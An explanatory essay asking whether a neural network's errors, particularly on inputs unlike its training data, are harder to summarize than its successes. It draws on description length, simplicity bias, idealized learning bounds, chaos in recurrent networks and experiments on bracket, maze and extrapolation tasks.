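# Why a model's errors may be harder to summarize than its successes

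## What it means to summarize a model's behavior

A neural network is a computer program whose behavior depends on a large collection of numbers, called weights. A training procedure sets the weights by starting from random values and adjusting them until the program's outputs match the answers in a set of examples. When the trained network, or model, does its task correctly, describing the task also describes what the model does. For example, suppose a network's task is to decide whether a string of parentheses has as many opening parentheses as closing ones. If we know it is always right, we can predict its answer to any string, including one nobody has tried. If we know only that it is sometimes wrong, we can't predict its answer to any particular string, because we don't know which ones it gets wrong.

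The hypothesis considered here goes further: for many networks, especially on inputs unlike their training examples, no full description of the failures is much shorter than the network itself. The evidence is mixed, and whether the hypothesis holds depends largely on what counts as a summary.

Part of this idea goes back to *Rules of Rightness*, a 1954 lecture in Chicago in which Michael Polanyi concluded that "rules of rightness can never account for failure." His example was a machine's patent, which explains how the parts work together to serve the machine's purpose. The patent applies to every machine built on that principle, whatever its size or material, but it doesn't cover burst boilers or snapped crankshafts. To explain those, an engineer has to look at strain and corrosion in one particular machine. Polanyi's argument shows that explaining a failure takes different terms from explaining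 a success, but not that the explanation has to be longer. "The crankshaft snapped" isn't in the patent, yet it is a very short explanation of why the engine stopped.

Simon (1996), in *The Sciences of the Artificial*, gives a reason to expect a device's failures to be more specific to its construction than its successes. A designer can use either a notched wheel with a ratchet or ten electrical switches that stand for binary digits to build a device that counts to a thousand, and both devices will count alike. Only overload exposes the construction, as when too much weight on a bridge reveals the properties of its materials. Simon's example can be extended to faults. If the switch worth 512 sticks in the off position, every count from 512 upward reads 512 too low. A worn notch on the wheel would produce quite different errors. The failures therefore depend on the mechanism in a way the successes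 do not, but one sentence can still describe them in either device. Whether one sentence could describe the errors of a network with thousands or billions of weights is an empirical question.

### Inputs unlike the training data

The training distribution is the process that generates the training examples. For the bracket task, this process might generate random strings of up to 40 characters. A new string from the same process is an in-distribution input. An out-of-distribution (OOD) input is of a kind that was absent or very rare in training, such as a string of 400 characters. Length generalization is correct performance on sequences longer than any in training.

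Researchers treat length generalization as a sign that a model has learned the real algorithm rather than shortcuts that work only at familiar lengths. Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026), in *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*, explain that length matters because competing behaviors agree on every training string below some threshold length, so more data of that length cannot separate them. In the bracket task, suppose a network counts opening and closing brackets but each count stops at 20. It is never wrong on strings of up to 40 characters, but a 41-character string can have 21 opening brackets and 20 closing ones, and the network will call them equal.

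Two network designs come up often in this field. A recurrent neural network (RNN) reads a sequence one symbol at a time and carries a list of numbers, the hidden state, from each step to the next. For the bracket task, the hidden state could hold the running difference between the two counts. Because the network applies the same update at every step, small inaccuracies can build up over a long sequence. In some networks, tiny differences in the state grow exponentially, which mathematicians call chaos. A transformer, the design behind most large language models, keeps a separate set of numbers for each position in the sequence. Each layer uses an operation called attention to compute weighted averages over those positions. On a long input, the transformer has to weigh more positions than it did in training.

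Long inputs still cause problems for current designs, but to different degrees. *Length Generalization Needs Proper Regularization* (2026) reports that transformers got worse at long inputs the longer they trained. *Large Learning Rates Impair Length Generalization* (2026) reports that Mamba-3, a recent model that also carries a state forward, had only 8 to 12% higher perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts the next word or word fragment) on text up to 64 times its training length.

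### The error record and its length

An error record lists every input in some set that a model gets wrong, along with the model's answer to each. Its description length, also called its Kolmogorov complexity, is the number of bits in the shortest program that prints the record and then stops.

Grünwald's *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle* illustrates the idea with three sequences of 10,000 bits. The first is 0001 repeated 2,500 times, which a one-line loop can print. The second comes from tosses of a fair coin, and the shortest program for it almost certainly just contains the whole sequence. The third has about four times as many 0s as 1s, in no evident order, and compresses to some fraction of its length. A short program can also generate a sequence with no obvious pattern, such as the digits of π to any length.

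Grünwald also gives two limits on the definition. Changing the programming language changes the description length by at most a constant, which hardly matters for long sequences but can matter a lot for short ones. And no program can find the shortest description of every sequence, so in practice people measure length with a restricted code, which gives an upper bound on the length of the shortest description.

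Suppose a yes/no model is wrong on 50 of 1,000 inputs, and the person who wants the error record already has the inputs, the correct rule and the total of 50. If the errors are scattered without any pattern, the record has to identify which set of 50 inputs the model got wrong. There are C(1000, 50) possible sets, about 9.5 × 10^84, so identifying one takes log2 C(1000, 50), or about 282 bits. If the errors are instead exactly the 50 longest inputs, the record can just say "the longest ones, from this rank on". A rank between 1 and 1,000 takes about 10 bits, and the phrase adds a small fixed number of bits.

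Most real cases presumably fall somewhere in between. Suppose 40 of the errors are among the 100 longest inputs and the other 10 are scattered over the remaining 900. Describing the errors then takes 10 bits for the cut-off, about 6 for the split between the two groups, and about 170 for the positions within them (log2 C(100, 40) + log2 C(900, 10)). The total is 186 bits, a third less than the original 282, and this saving measures how much of the pattern of failures length explains.

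The error rate is already a summary of sorts. Without it, a plain list of right and wrong would take 1,000 bits, one per input. Like the surplus of 0s in Grünwald's third sequence, it is a statistical regularity: it forecasts how many of the next thousand answers will be wrong and is no help with which. The gap between such a summary and a rule widens with more inputs. For a million inputs and the same 5% of scattered errors, the list grows to about 286,000 bits, while the cut-off rank needs 20. (The list need not grow forever, since anyone with the weights can rerun the network and mark its answers.)

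A model with a high error rate can still have a short record. Identifying 950 scattered errors out of 1,000 answers takes 282 bits, the same as identifying 50, because one can list the correct answers instead. The record is longest with 500 scattered errors, at about 995 bits. A yes/no model that is always wrong can be described very briefly as the negation of the correct rule. This works only because each question has a single wrong answer. With ten possible answers, each error could be any of nine wrong answers, so recording which ones the model gave can add as many as 158 bits for 50 errors.

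### Short, fast and readable descriptions

Description length measures one of at least three properties people want in a summary. A description is short if it takes far fewer bits than the network's weights. It is fast if it gives the model's answer with much less computation than running the network. It is readable if it consists of words or a simple rule that lets a person predict new cases. A description often has all three properties, as "wrong on the 50 longest inputs" does, but it can have some without the others.

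Rule 30, a program studied by the computer scientist Stephen Wolfram, is short but may not be fast. It fills a grid of black and white cells row by row. As Wolfram · Collatz · Mahler's *Rule 30* explains, a new cell is black when exactly one of two things is true: the cell above and to the left is black, or at least one of the cells directly above and above-right is black. Starting from a single black cell, the middle column looks like a run of coin tosses. Imagine a model that is wrong on its nth input whenever the nth cell of that column is black. One line of logic describes all its errors, but the obvious way to find out whether it is wrong on input one million is to compute a million rows. In 2019 Wolfram offered prizes for answering three open questions about the rule. According to Silicon UK's *Stephen Wolfram Announces $30,000 in Prizes in Rule 30 Contest*, one question was whether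 computing the nth cell always takes at least on the order of n steps. A table recording whether the model is wrong on each input would take almost no work to use, but it would be as long as the list of inputs.

A description can also be short and quick to compute but still useless to a reader. Computer games draw their random events from pseudorandom number generators, small deterministic programs whose output shows no discernible pattern. Gegell (2026), in *Reversing Factorio's RNG*, shows that a player who knows the generator's algorithm and current internal state can predict the game's "random" events by running the same calculation alongside it. If a model's errors followed such a generator, a few lines of code would predict every error, but someone studying the errors without the code would see only random-looking errors at a steady rate.

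*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) defines structure in a way that depends on the observer. Among the programs that run within a fixed time limit, the definition selects the one that gives the shortest total encoding of the data. The bits in that program count as structure, and the bits still needed to specify the data count as randomness. The same data can therefore be structured for an observer with plenty of computing time and random for one with little. A finding that a model's errors have no pattern is incomplete unless it includes how much computation went into the search.

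Readable descriptions of a model's errors often cover only some of them. *Label-Descriptive Patterns and Their Application to Characterizing Classification Errors* (Hedderich, Fischer and colleagues, 2021) looks for combinations of words that mark the questions a model gets wrong. Its example uses five questions about a picture, three of which the model answers wrongly. The pair "how" and "many" occurs in two of the three failures and in neither success, which suggests trouble with counting. The word "ducks" occurs in both groups, so it doesn't help distinguish them. No pattern covers the remaining failure, "What are the ducks eating?" The method keeps a pattern if it saves more bits than it takes to state, which is the same kind of count as in the 50-in-1,000 example. *What could go wrong?* (2024) similarly looks for sentences that describe the visual conditions in which an image model underperforms.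 Such a sentence can be true and help an engineer decide what data to collect, but still leave most of the individual errors unpredicted.

### Whether success looks simple only because the task has a name

A fair objection to comparing summaries of successes and errors is that "It counts brackets correctly" is short because the listener already knows what counting is and which task the network is for. Polanyi argued that someone could map an unknown machine down to the last atom and predict everything it will do, and still be unable to tell its proper operation from a breakdown. Similarly, a network's weights determine its answers, but which answers are errors depends on a rule that people supply.

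In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Wattenberg and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers to accept or reject strings of brackets, choosing the training strings so that two rules fit equally well. One rule requires only equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. The other also requires proper nesting, so that every closing bracket matches an earlier opening bracket. All the models reached at least 99% accuracy on in-distribution strings. Li and colleagues then tested them on 1,000 strings with equal numbers of each bracket but improper nesting, for which the two rules give different answers, and scored them by the nesting rule. One group of models scored close to 0%, though nearly all of their answers were correct by the equal-numbers rule.

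The objection is right that "error" has no meaning without a rule, so any comparison has to name a rule and count the bits needed to state it. The two-part code in Grünwald's account of description length does this by adding the bits needed to state a rule to the bits needed to list its exceptions. The total covers only the rule when the model succeeds, but when it fails, the description must also list the exceptions or use another rule that fits the answers better. This measure correctly counts Li and colleagues' low-scoring models as simple, because switching to the equal-numbers rule removes nearly all the exceptions.

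How strong the objection is depends on the task. Success at the bracket task has a short description even for a listener who has never heard of brackets, because a program that compares two counts takes only a few lines. Nobody has a program that short for labeling photographs. People understand "it labels photographs correctly" because they can label photographs themselves, but the rule behind it may be very long when measured in bits. Tasks like photograph labeling therefore cannot show that success has a short description and failure has none.

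### A testable form of the hypothesis

A clean test needs a task whose rule fits in a few lines of code, a network that follows the rule almost perfectly in distribution, and a large set of out-of-distribution inputs on which the network makes many errors. The hypothesis predicts that, given the rule and the inputs, the best available description of the errors keeps growing as inputs are added, until it is comparable in size to the weights. The set has to be large because, for a thousand inputs, even a plain list of the errors takes only 282 bits, which is smaller than almost any network.

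A short program that reproduces the errors would refute the prediction for that network, provided it also works on inputs that weren't used to find it. This condition is needed because a rule with enough special clauses can fit any list of past mistakes. A program that reproduces only some of the errors is evidence against the prediction in proportion to the bits it saves. Failed searches for such programs support the prediction but cannot prove it, because no procedure can certify in general that a shorter description does not exist. How strongly they support it depends on how many kinds of rule the searchers tried and how much computation they used.

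The other two senses need separate tests. A predictor that flags the network's errors on new inputs, using a small fraction of the computation needed to run the network, would be evidence against the claim that failures have no fast description. Readability has to be tested with people. Li and colleagues count the ability to simulate a model, or predict its behavior on new inputs, as one form of understanding it. A readable description of failures meets that standard if people who have it can predict the model's next errors better than people who know only its error rate.

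## What theory says about the length of an error description

For a yes/no task on a finite list of inputs in a fixed order, the correct answers form a string of bits, f (for the rule), with 1 for yes and 0 for no. The model's answers form another string, m. The error record, e, has a 1 wherever f and m differ and a 0 elsewhere. This comparison is called XOR, for "exclusive or", and written e = f XOR m. If the correct answers to four questions are 1100 and the model answers 1010, then e is 0110, because the model is wrong on the middle two.

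Any two of these strings determine the third. Flipping the correct answers at the places marked in e, for instance, gives back the model's answers: 1100 XOR 0110 = 1010. Now write K(x) for the description length of x. A program that prints m and a program that prints f, joined by an instruction to compare their outputs, make a program that prints e. Therefore:

K(e) ≤ K(m) + K(f)

In the same way, programs for e and f combine into a program for m. That gives K(m) ≤ K(e) + K(f), or:

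K(e) ≥ K(m) − K(f)

Both bounds hold up to small terms, which pay for the comparing instruction and for marking where one program ends and the next begins. In words, the errors carry at least as much complexity as the model has beyond the rule, and describing them never takes more than describing the model and the rule together. If the rule takes 500 bits and the model's answers take 100,000, the error record takes between 99,500 and 100,500. (With ten possible answers, numbered 0 to 9, subtraction that wraps around does the job of XOR.)

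So when the rule is short, the model's errors are about as complicated as its whole behavior on those inputs. The bracket network whose counts stop at 20 is a simple case. A few lines of code describe all its answers, so a few lines also describe its errors.

Swapping m and f in the argument gives K(e) ≥ K(f) − K(m), so a very simple model can have a very complex error record when the correct rule f is long. Suppose the task is to say whether a photograph contains a cat, and the model always answers yes. Its errors are exactly the photographs without cats, so specifying them takes as many bits as specifying the correct labels.

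### The weights as a ceiling

Anyone with the weights and the rule can regenerate the network's errors, so the errors never need a description longer than a fixed length. For example, 10,000 weights stored at 16 bits each take 160,000 bits. If the network makes scattered errors on 5% of inputs, a plain list of them reaches that length at about 560,000 inputs, after which the weights are shorter. Since any network's errors can be described this way, the hypothesis can only mean that no description is much shorter, faster or more readable than the network.

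The list of weights can also be far longer than needed to describe the function the network computes. Some units may have no effect on the output, and reordering the units within a layer changes the list of weights but not the answers. Even a network with a billion weights can compute a very simple function, such as answering yes to every question. The lower bound on the length of the error description depends on K(m), the description length of the function, so a large number of weights is not evidence that the errors are complex.

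For networks trained on artificial tasks, there is a further complication. Suppose the training examples and the initial weights both come from a pseudorandom generator. Then anyone can reproduce the weights exactly by running the training program again with the same seed, on hardware that rounds numbers the same way. A self-contained training program for a small network might take a few kilobytes, however many weights it produces. Taken literally as a claim about Kolmogorov complexity, the hypothesis is therefore false for any such network whose weights take up much more space than that. But to use this description, one has to retrain the network, which takes far more computation than running it, and reading the program tells nobody which inputs will go wrong. The version worth testing limits computation: among descriptions that cost no more to use than the network itself, none is much shorter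 than the weights. (Networks trained on human text don't raise this problem, because no short program generates the text.)

### What the training data leave open

Whether K(m) is large on unfamiliar inputs depends on how training affects the model's behavior there, which the training data constrain only indirectly. Training lowers the loss, which measures how far the model's outputs are from the correct answers on the training examples. Two networks that give the same outputs on every training example therefore have the same loss, even if they differ on other inputs.

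In *Principled Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Simplicity*, Ge, Wang and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this with small networks trained to copy three numbers from input to output. The training inputs clustered around four corners of a cube, and the test inputs around the other four. A network trained only on the first four corners also copied correctly at the others. The researchers then trained more than 100 networks to copy near the first four corners but give various wrong outputs near the rest. These networks also fit the original data, so that data alone could not rule them out.

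Suppose a yes/no task has 128 possible inputs and the training set contains 64 of them. There are 2^64 ways to answer the other 64, and all fit the training data perfectly. Because there are few short descriptions, fewer than one in a thousand of these ways has a description more than 10 bits shorter than a plain list of the 64 answers. A learner that picked one of the 2^64 ways at random would be wrong on about half the unseen inputs, and its errors would almost certainly have no pattern.

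Real learners don't pick a function at random. *Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026) attributes the choice to the architecture, any symmetry the designer builds in, the tendencies of the training algorithm, the scale of the initial weights, and the decision of when to stop training. None of these comes from the data, so whether errors outside the data are simple depends on whether these influences favor simple functions.

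### The bias toward simple functions

Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, studied networks that take seven bits as input and give one bit as output. Such a network has 128 possible inputs, so 128 bits are enough to record all its answers. The networks had ten layers of 40 units and more than 13,000 weights. The researchers drew 100 million random settings of the weights, without any training, and recorded which function each one computed. They measured a function's complexity with a Lempel–Ziv score, which is low when the string of 128 answers repeats patterns and can therefore be compressed.

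A random network was far more likely to produce a given simple function than a given complex one. A function's probability fell roughly by half with each extra bit of complexity. The number of functions roughly doubles with each extra bit, so the two effects nearly cancelled, and the network was about equally likely to produce a function at any level of complexity. By contrast, a function picked uniformly from all 2^128 would almost always be complex.

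To test whether this bias matters for learning, Mingard and colleagues weakened it while leaving the rest of the network unchanged. They drew the initial weights from a wider range, which puts networks with tanh units into a chaotic regime. Even then, the simplest functions were about 10^25 times as likely as the average function. But complex functions are so numerous that these networks usually computed one of them.

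The researchers then trained both kinds of network on 64 of the 128 inputs until the networks made no training errors, and tested them on the other 64. They repeated this from 1,000 random starting points for each target function. The strongly biased networks most often learned a function simpler than the target, while the weakly biased ones typically learned more complex functions. The weakly biased networks made many more errors on simple targets, and both kinds did badly on very complex targets.

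The XOR bounds imply that if the learned function is simpler than the target, describing its errors takes at most about twice as many bits as describing the target rule. For a task with a short rule, the errors also have a short description, contrary to the hypothesis. If the learned function is much more complex than the target, describing the errors takes at least as many bits as the difference in complexity between the two functions. The same architecture can therefore make errors with short or long descriptions, depending on its initial weights.

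This is real evidence against the hypothesis as a claim about description length, but it comes from a very small experiment. The 64 test inputs were new to the networks but not unusual, since they came from the same set of 128 as the training inputs. Given the rule, the errors on 64 inputs can always be described in about 64 bits or fewer, so no experiment of this size could show an error record growing to the length of the weights. Mingard and colleagues also trained networks on handwritten digits and small photographs, where a wider spread of initial weights and more layers again led to more errors. For these tasks, they estimated complexity from how densely the boundaries between classes are packed and did not measure the length of the error record.

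Other work suggests that the bias extends well beyond small Boolean tasks. *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) cites findings that transformers typically learn patterns involving few parts of the input before those involving many. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026) concludes from a range of studies that modern architectures strongly favor compressible functions, though less so in the chaotic regime. But the bias is not inevitable. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) mentions networks whose designers chose special units to favor complex functions.

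A preference for simplicity doesn't guarantee correct answers. Ge and colleagues prove that a learner with a penalty on complexity will find the correct model, including on OOD inputs, but they assume that the correct model is the simplest one that fits the training data. If a wrong rule is simpler, the same penalty favors the wrong rule. The bracket models that learned to check only for equal numbers may be a case of this, since that rule is simpler than proper nesting. (Ge and colleagues measure simplicity by the size of the weights, which is not the same as description length. One of their deliberately spoiled networks copied near the training corners and swapped 0s and 1s near the others. It had larger weights than the correct network, but one sentence describes its errors.)

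*Sometimes less is more* also cites work in which networks relied entirely on the simplest available feature and failed badly when that feature became unreliable. The standard illustration is a classifier that learns from photographs of cows on grass and camels on sand, then mislabels a cow in a desert. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) built a version with handwritten digits in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*. A linear classifier had to separate 0–4 from 5–9, and each image came with an extra number that stood for the background. This number tended to agree with the correct class during training but always pointed to the wrong one in the test. The more closely it had agreed in training, the lower the test accuracy was, even though the digits alone were enough to get every answer right.

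"It relies on the background" is a short, readable explanation of this failure, but it describes the error record poorly. Every test image had a misleading background, and the classifier still got some of them right. A description that identified those images would have to include how strongly each digit's shape favored the correct label.

### An error bound that covers unfamiliar inputs

A separate line of theory offers a guarantee that doesn't depend on where the inputs come from. It starts from Solomonoff induction, an idealized prediction method from 1964. In outline, it treats every program as a candidate predictor, gives shorter programs more weight at the start, and, as data come in, shifts weight toward the programs that predict well.

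Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, describes a bound on the loss of a weighted mixture of predictors. A prediction's loss is −log2 of the probability it gave to what happened. If a predictor starts with weight w, the mixture's total loss exceeds that predictor's by at most −log2 w on any sequence. This is because the probability the mixture gives to a sequence is a weighted sum over all the predictors, so it is at least w times the probability that this predictor gives. If a K-bit program starts with weight 2^−K, the mixture's total loss is therefore at most K bits more than the program's.

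No real learner can match this ideal. Sterkenburg gives a version of the philosopher Hilary Putnam's argument that every computable predictor fails to learn some sequence that a program can generate. Such a sequence results from always choosing a next bit to which the predictor assigns a probability of at most 50%. Every trained network is computable, so the argument applies to all of them.

*From SLT to AIT*, an essay written at the AI company Goodfire, derives a weaker bound for an idealized learner that uses a neural network. The learner starts by treating every weight setting in some finite region as equally likely. After each labeled example, it uses Bayes' rule to raise the probability of the settings that predicted the label well, and it answers with an average over all the settings. Each setting has a value C, which is −log2 of the fraction of the region whose settings make nearly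 the same predictions as it does on every possible input. Over any number of examples, the learner's expected total loss is at most any one setting's loss plus its C, plus a small allowance per example for the slight differences in predictions. C corresponds to program length in Solomonoff induction. The derivation doesn't require the inputs to keep coming from the same source, so the examples could switch from outdoor photographs to indoor ones.

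For example, suppose one setting in 2^1000 follows the correct rule almost exactly, so that C is 1,000 bits. Each wrong answer to a yes/no question adds at least one bit to the learner's total log loss, because the learner must have given the correct answer a probability of one half or less. If we ignore the small allowance, the learner makes at most 1,000 mistakes, however many questions it gets. This limit doesn't determine which questions the learner gets wrong, so the 1,000 mistakes could all fall on the longest inputs or be scattered at random.

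The bound also requires the learner to see the correct answer after every question, including the unfamiliar ones, but most networks stop learning before people use them. In the bracket task, suppose the training strings fit both the equal-numbers rule and the nesting rule, and the equal-numbers rule takes up 1,023 times as much of the region of weights as the nesting rule. On its first string with equal numbers but improper nesting, the ideal learner gives the correct answer a probability of 1 in 1,024 and loses 10 bits. It then sees the label, discards every setting that follows the equal-numbers rule, and never makes this mistake again. If it had stopped learning after training, it would get all 1,000 such strings wrong.

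Gradient training also differs from the ideal because it ends with a single weight setting instead of an average over many. Mingard and colleagues found that, in small networks, training reached particular functions about as often as randomly sampling weights that fit the data would. The idealized learner is therefore a reasonable guide to which functions training finds, at least at that scale. The limit on mistakes still doesn't apply, because the trained network doesn't learn from its errors in use.

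The link between networks and programs is also incomplete. *From SLT to AIT* conjectures that learning with programs can match learning with a network, with an added penalty for describing the network's architecture. The reverse conjecture, that a network can match a learner that uses programs, is probably false for some architectures, and the essay does not prove it even for transformers that write out intermediate steps. So the bound gives no reason to expect a gradient-trained network to make few OOD errors, and it has no bearing on whether those errors have a short description.

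### Learned programs and fitted curves

Some researchers suggest that deep learning is a practical form of program synthesis, in which training searches for short programs that explain the data. If so, a network's errors should resemble software bugs. They would come from running the wrong program, or the right program outside its working range, and a person who found the program could describe the errors briefly. The exception would be a network that had only memorized its examples. Small transformers trained on modular addition, which wraps around like the hours on a clock, first memorize the training pairs and do no better than chance on others. Much later in training, they switch to a compact trigonometric method that works on new pairs. If the program-synthesis view is right, their errors should need a long description in the first stage and a short one, if any, in the second.

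Rocha and colleagues argue instead that an ordinary network fits a flexible curve to its data and learns the true rule only in special cases. Their account predicts that failures grow gradually, without warning, as inputs move away from the data. The network performs the same operations on unfamiliar inputs as on familiar ones, so its answers look just as confident. In one test, six separately trained networks extrapolated a rippling surface and disagreed with one another by less than a quarter of their actual error, so their disagreement would have been a poor quick test for errors there.

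Errors that grow gradually can still be simple to describe. A network made of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged, computes a function made of straight pieces. Rocha and colleagues trained such networks to compute x² for x between −3 and 3. Inside that range, the pieces follow the curve closely. Beyond 3, the last piece continues at about 6x − 9, so the error is about (x − 3)². At x = 6, the true answer is 36 and the network gives about 27. That one formula covers every error to the right of the training data. The tiny errors inside the training range take longer to describe here, because one has to give the position and slope of each piece.

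This simplicity depends on there being only one input number and so only two directions in which to leave the data. With many input numbers, the straight pieces become regions of a high-dimensional space, and a large network can have a great many of them. Each region has its own linear formula, so moving in different directions can lead to different errors. (In some networks, answers far from the data settle toward a constant, which is simpler still.)

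Errors can also be harder to describe in tasks that take many steps. Rocha and colleagues show that when a model chains fitted operations together, errors carry over from each step to the next, and the total error can grow geometrically if the steps magnify differences. An error of 0.0001 that doubles at every step exceeds 100 after 20 steps. The final answer then depends on tiny inaccuracies at every step, and there may be no formula as short as (x − 3)² that describes where it goes wrong.

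## Chaotic dynamics in trained networks

An error that doubles at every step soon outgrows everything else if nothing limits it. If a system's numbers must stay within a fixed range, the doubling instead drives nearby states apart until they are unrelated, and the result is chaos. A standard example is the map x → 4x(1 − x), which turns any number between 0 and 1 into a number in the same range. Starting from 0.3, it gives 0.84, 0.5376, then about 0.994, and the sequence never repeats.

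The Lyapunov exponent measures how fast nearby states separate. Each step multiplies a tiny difference between states by some factor, and the exponent is the average of that factor's natural logarithm over many steps. If the exponent is λ, a tiny difference grows by a factor of about e^(λt) in t steps. For this map, the factor is the size of the slope, |4 − 8x|, so differences shrink when x is near 0.5 and almost quadruple when x is near 0 or 1. On average they double, so the exponent is ln 2, or about 0.69 per step.

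If we write x as sin²(πθ), the doubling becomes exact, because each step of the map doubles θ and drops the whole-number part. In binary, this moves every digit one place to the left and deletes the leading digit. Someone who knows θ to 50 bits loses one bit per step, and after about 50 steps knows nothing about where the sequence is. Ordinary computer arithmetic keeps 53 bits, so a simulation stops matching the true sequence after about as many steps.

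Suppose a model is wrong on its nth input whenever the nth number in the sequence is above 0.5. This happens exactly when two neighboring binary digits of θ differ, so the error record is little more than a copy of the starting value's digits. If the starting value is 0.3, one line of code describes the whole record, however long it gets. If a million coin tosses determine its binary digits, a record of a million answers takes about a million bits to describe, but all of that complexity was already in the starting value and the chaos added none.

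Chaos alone does not make a system's description long, though it does limit prediction. It rules out long forecasts from imprecise data. It generally rules out fast forecasts too, because predicting n steps ahead takes about n digits of the initial state, and for most chaotic systems no known method is better than computing every step. (Computational irreducibility, the idea that some systems allow no shortcut at all, is a stronger claim.) The rule governing a trained network's dynamics is its weights, so chaos in its hidden state is little evidence about whether its errors have a shorter description than the weights.

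### A stable path through a chaotic network

A neuroscience experiment comes closest to showing order where a network was trained and disorder elsewhere. In *Complexity without chaos*, Laje and Buonomano (2012) used ten recurrent networks of 800 units each. The connections were random and strong, with a gain of 1.8. In large networks of this kind, a gain above 1 produces chaos.

A 50-millisecond input pulse started each run. The researchers first ran the untrained network without noise and recorded every unit's activity over the next two seconds. A learning rule then adjusted the connections so that each unit stayed close to its own recording. The network was therefore learning to reliably repeat activity it had already produced once. Before training, any small difference in its starting state led to a different path.

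After training, the networks followed the recorded path from random starting states, with an average correlation of 0.96 between the new activity and the recording. When Laje and Buonomano injected noise continuously into all 800 units, the networks still reproduced the path almost perfectly at a noise level of 0.1, about 0.7% of the total strength of a unit's incoming connections. As a control, they used a second pulse whose path they had recorded but never trained. The networks could not reproduce that path, and the correlation (−0.17) was not significantly different from zero.

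The Lyapunov exponents changed in the same way. Before training, they were 7.12 per second following the first pulse and 7.29 following the second. At that rate, a difference doubles about every tenth of a second and grows more than a millionfold in two seconds. After training, the average exponent on the trained path was 0.05, indistinguishable from zero, although nearby paths still diverged in one of the ten networks. Following the control pulse, it was 3.05, which was lower than before training but still indicated chaos. Between 8 and 10 seconds, well outside the training window, eight of the ten networks were behaving chaotically and the other two had entered limit cycles, repeating the same loop of activity.

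Laje and Buonomano also trained a network to drive a simulated pen that wrote "Chaos" after one pulse and "Neuron" after another. An extra pulse partway through a word knocked the pen off course, but the network returned to its trained path within a few hundred milliseconds and the writing became legible again.

The same weights produce both kinds of behavior, so differences between networks can't explain the contrast. On the trained path, the recording and a rough estimate of the starting state are enough to predict two seconds of activity, while predicting activity off the path takes the exact state and a full simulation. This supports the hypothesis that errors are harder to summarize, if summarizing means giving fast descriptions and forecasts from imprecise data.

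This result doesn't show that success has the shorter description. The target was itself chaotic activity with no simple rule behind it, so describing it takes either the recording or the original network. In the two networks that fell into limit cycles, behavior was arguably simpler outside the window than inside it. There was also no correct answer at 8 seconds, so the later activity, though disorderly, was not an error.

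Finding where the orderly region ends is a separate problem. When Laje and Buonomano shuffled the trained weights among the existing connections, stability disappeared even though the distribution of weights was unchanged, so stability depends on which weight each connection has. They wrote that it was impossible to describe why some paths in networks of this type are stable and others are not.

Theory has since made some progress on how training suppresses chaos. Vaidya (2026), in *Learning-Induced Dynamical Transition in Recurrent Neural Networks*, analyzed a very large random network that feeds its output back into itself while it learns to hold that output constant. As the output grows, the feedback becomes stronger, and at a critical level the chaotic fluctuations die out. The learning rate affects when this happens but not the critical level. Simulations agreed with the predicted course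 of learning. However, a constant output is a much simpler task than a two-second recording. The theory also follows the network only as it learns to produce the constant output, so it doesn't predict what the network would do elsewhere.

### Success without chaos

Chaos also occurs in networks that people train for practical tasks. Laurent and von Brecht (2016), in *A recurrent neural network without chaos*, studied the LSTM, a widely used RNN with gates. A gate is a learned factor between 0 and 1 that controls how much of the old state the network keeps or how much of the new input it lets in. Their smallest example was an LSTM with two units and randomly chosen weights. They ran it from 100,000 copies of one starting state, with each coordinate changed by at most 10^−7. After 200 steps, the states had spread over essentially the whole region that the network visits.

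They then took a 228-unit LSTM trained to predict the next word of English text and replaced all its inputs with zeros. The hidden state evolved chaotically, and two runs with nearly identical starts diverged. When the network received real words instead, two runs that began far apart converged after about 70 steps, because the words largely determined the state. The same trained network can therefore be chaotic on an input it would never normally receive and stable on the text it was trained to predict. Laje and Buonomano's network also showed both behaviors, but there the difference depended on how long the network had been running rather than on its input.

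Laurent and von Brecht also designed a network that cannot be chaotic on its own. Its update is:

h_t = f_t · tanh(h_{t−1}) + g_t · tanh(W x_t)

Here h_t is the hidden state, x_t is the current word, W is a matrix of weights, and f_t and g_t are gates. Without input, the second term is zero. The tanh function never increases a number's magnitude, and the gate f_t stays below a fixed value less than 1, so every unit shrinks toward zero whatever its starting value.

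This network predicted words almost as well as an LSTM with the same number of weights. On the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text, its perplexity was 106.3 against the LSTM's 105.1, where lower is better. On Text8, a larger collection, it was 142.0 against 139.9. Success at this task therefore doesn't require a network capable of chaos. The comparison covers only familiar text, so it doesn't show whether the chaos-free network also makes simpler errors on unfamiliar inputs. Its behavior is at least easier to explain, because any activity in the hidden state traces back to recent words. In one two-layer version, the slowest units in the second layer held information for about 100 steps after the input stopped, while those in the first layer held it for only 10 to 20.

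Networks that have to keep an exact running count can't forget in this way, so stability poses a different problem for them.

### Mazes larger than the training mazes

If disorderly dynamics caused errors, networks whose hidden state never settles should do worse on unfamiliar inputs. Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues tested this in *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks* (2024), using two networks from earlier work, DT-Net and PI-Net. Both repeatedly apply one block of computation to a picture of a maze, then output the path from start to finish. Their training mazes were 9 × 9 pixels, had no loops, and always started at a dead end.

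Knutson and colleagues tested DT-Net and PI-Net on mazes of up to 99 × 99 pixels, with 100 mazes at each size. Given 3,000 iterations, DT-Net solved all of them. PI-Net did nearly as well on smaller mazes but got worse above 59 × 59. They also examined 400 late iterations on mazes up to 69 × 69 to see whether the networks settled. PI-Net always reached a fixed point, where further iterations no longer changed its state. DT-Net usually kept alternating between two states, as it did on 98 of 100 mazes of size 59 × 59, and sometimes alternated between two loops of states.

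The network that usually failed to settle got every answer right, while the network that always settled made mistakes. Knutson and colleagues found no correlation between the type of dynamics and accuracy. This is possible because the final step, which reads off the path, discards much of the hidden state. Two quite different states can give the same path, so alternating between them doesn't change the answer.

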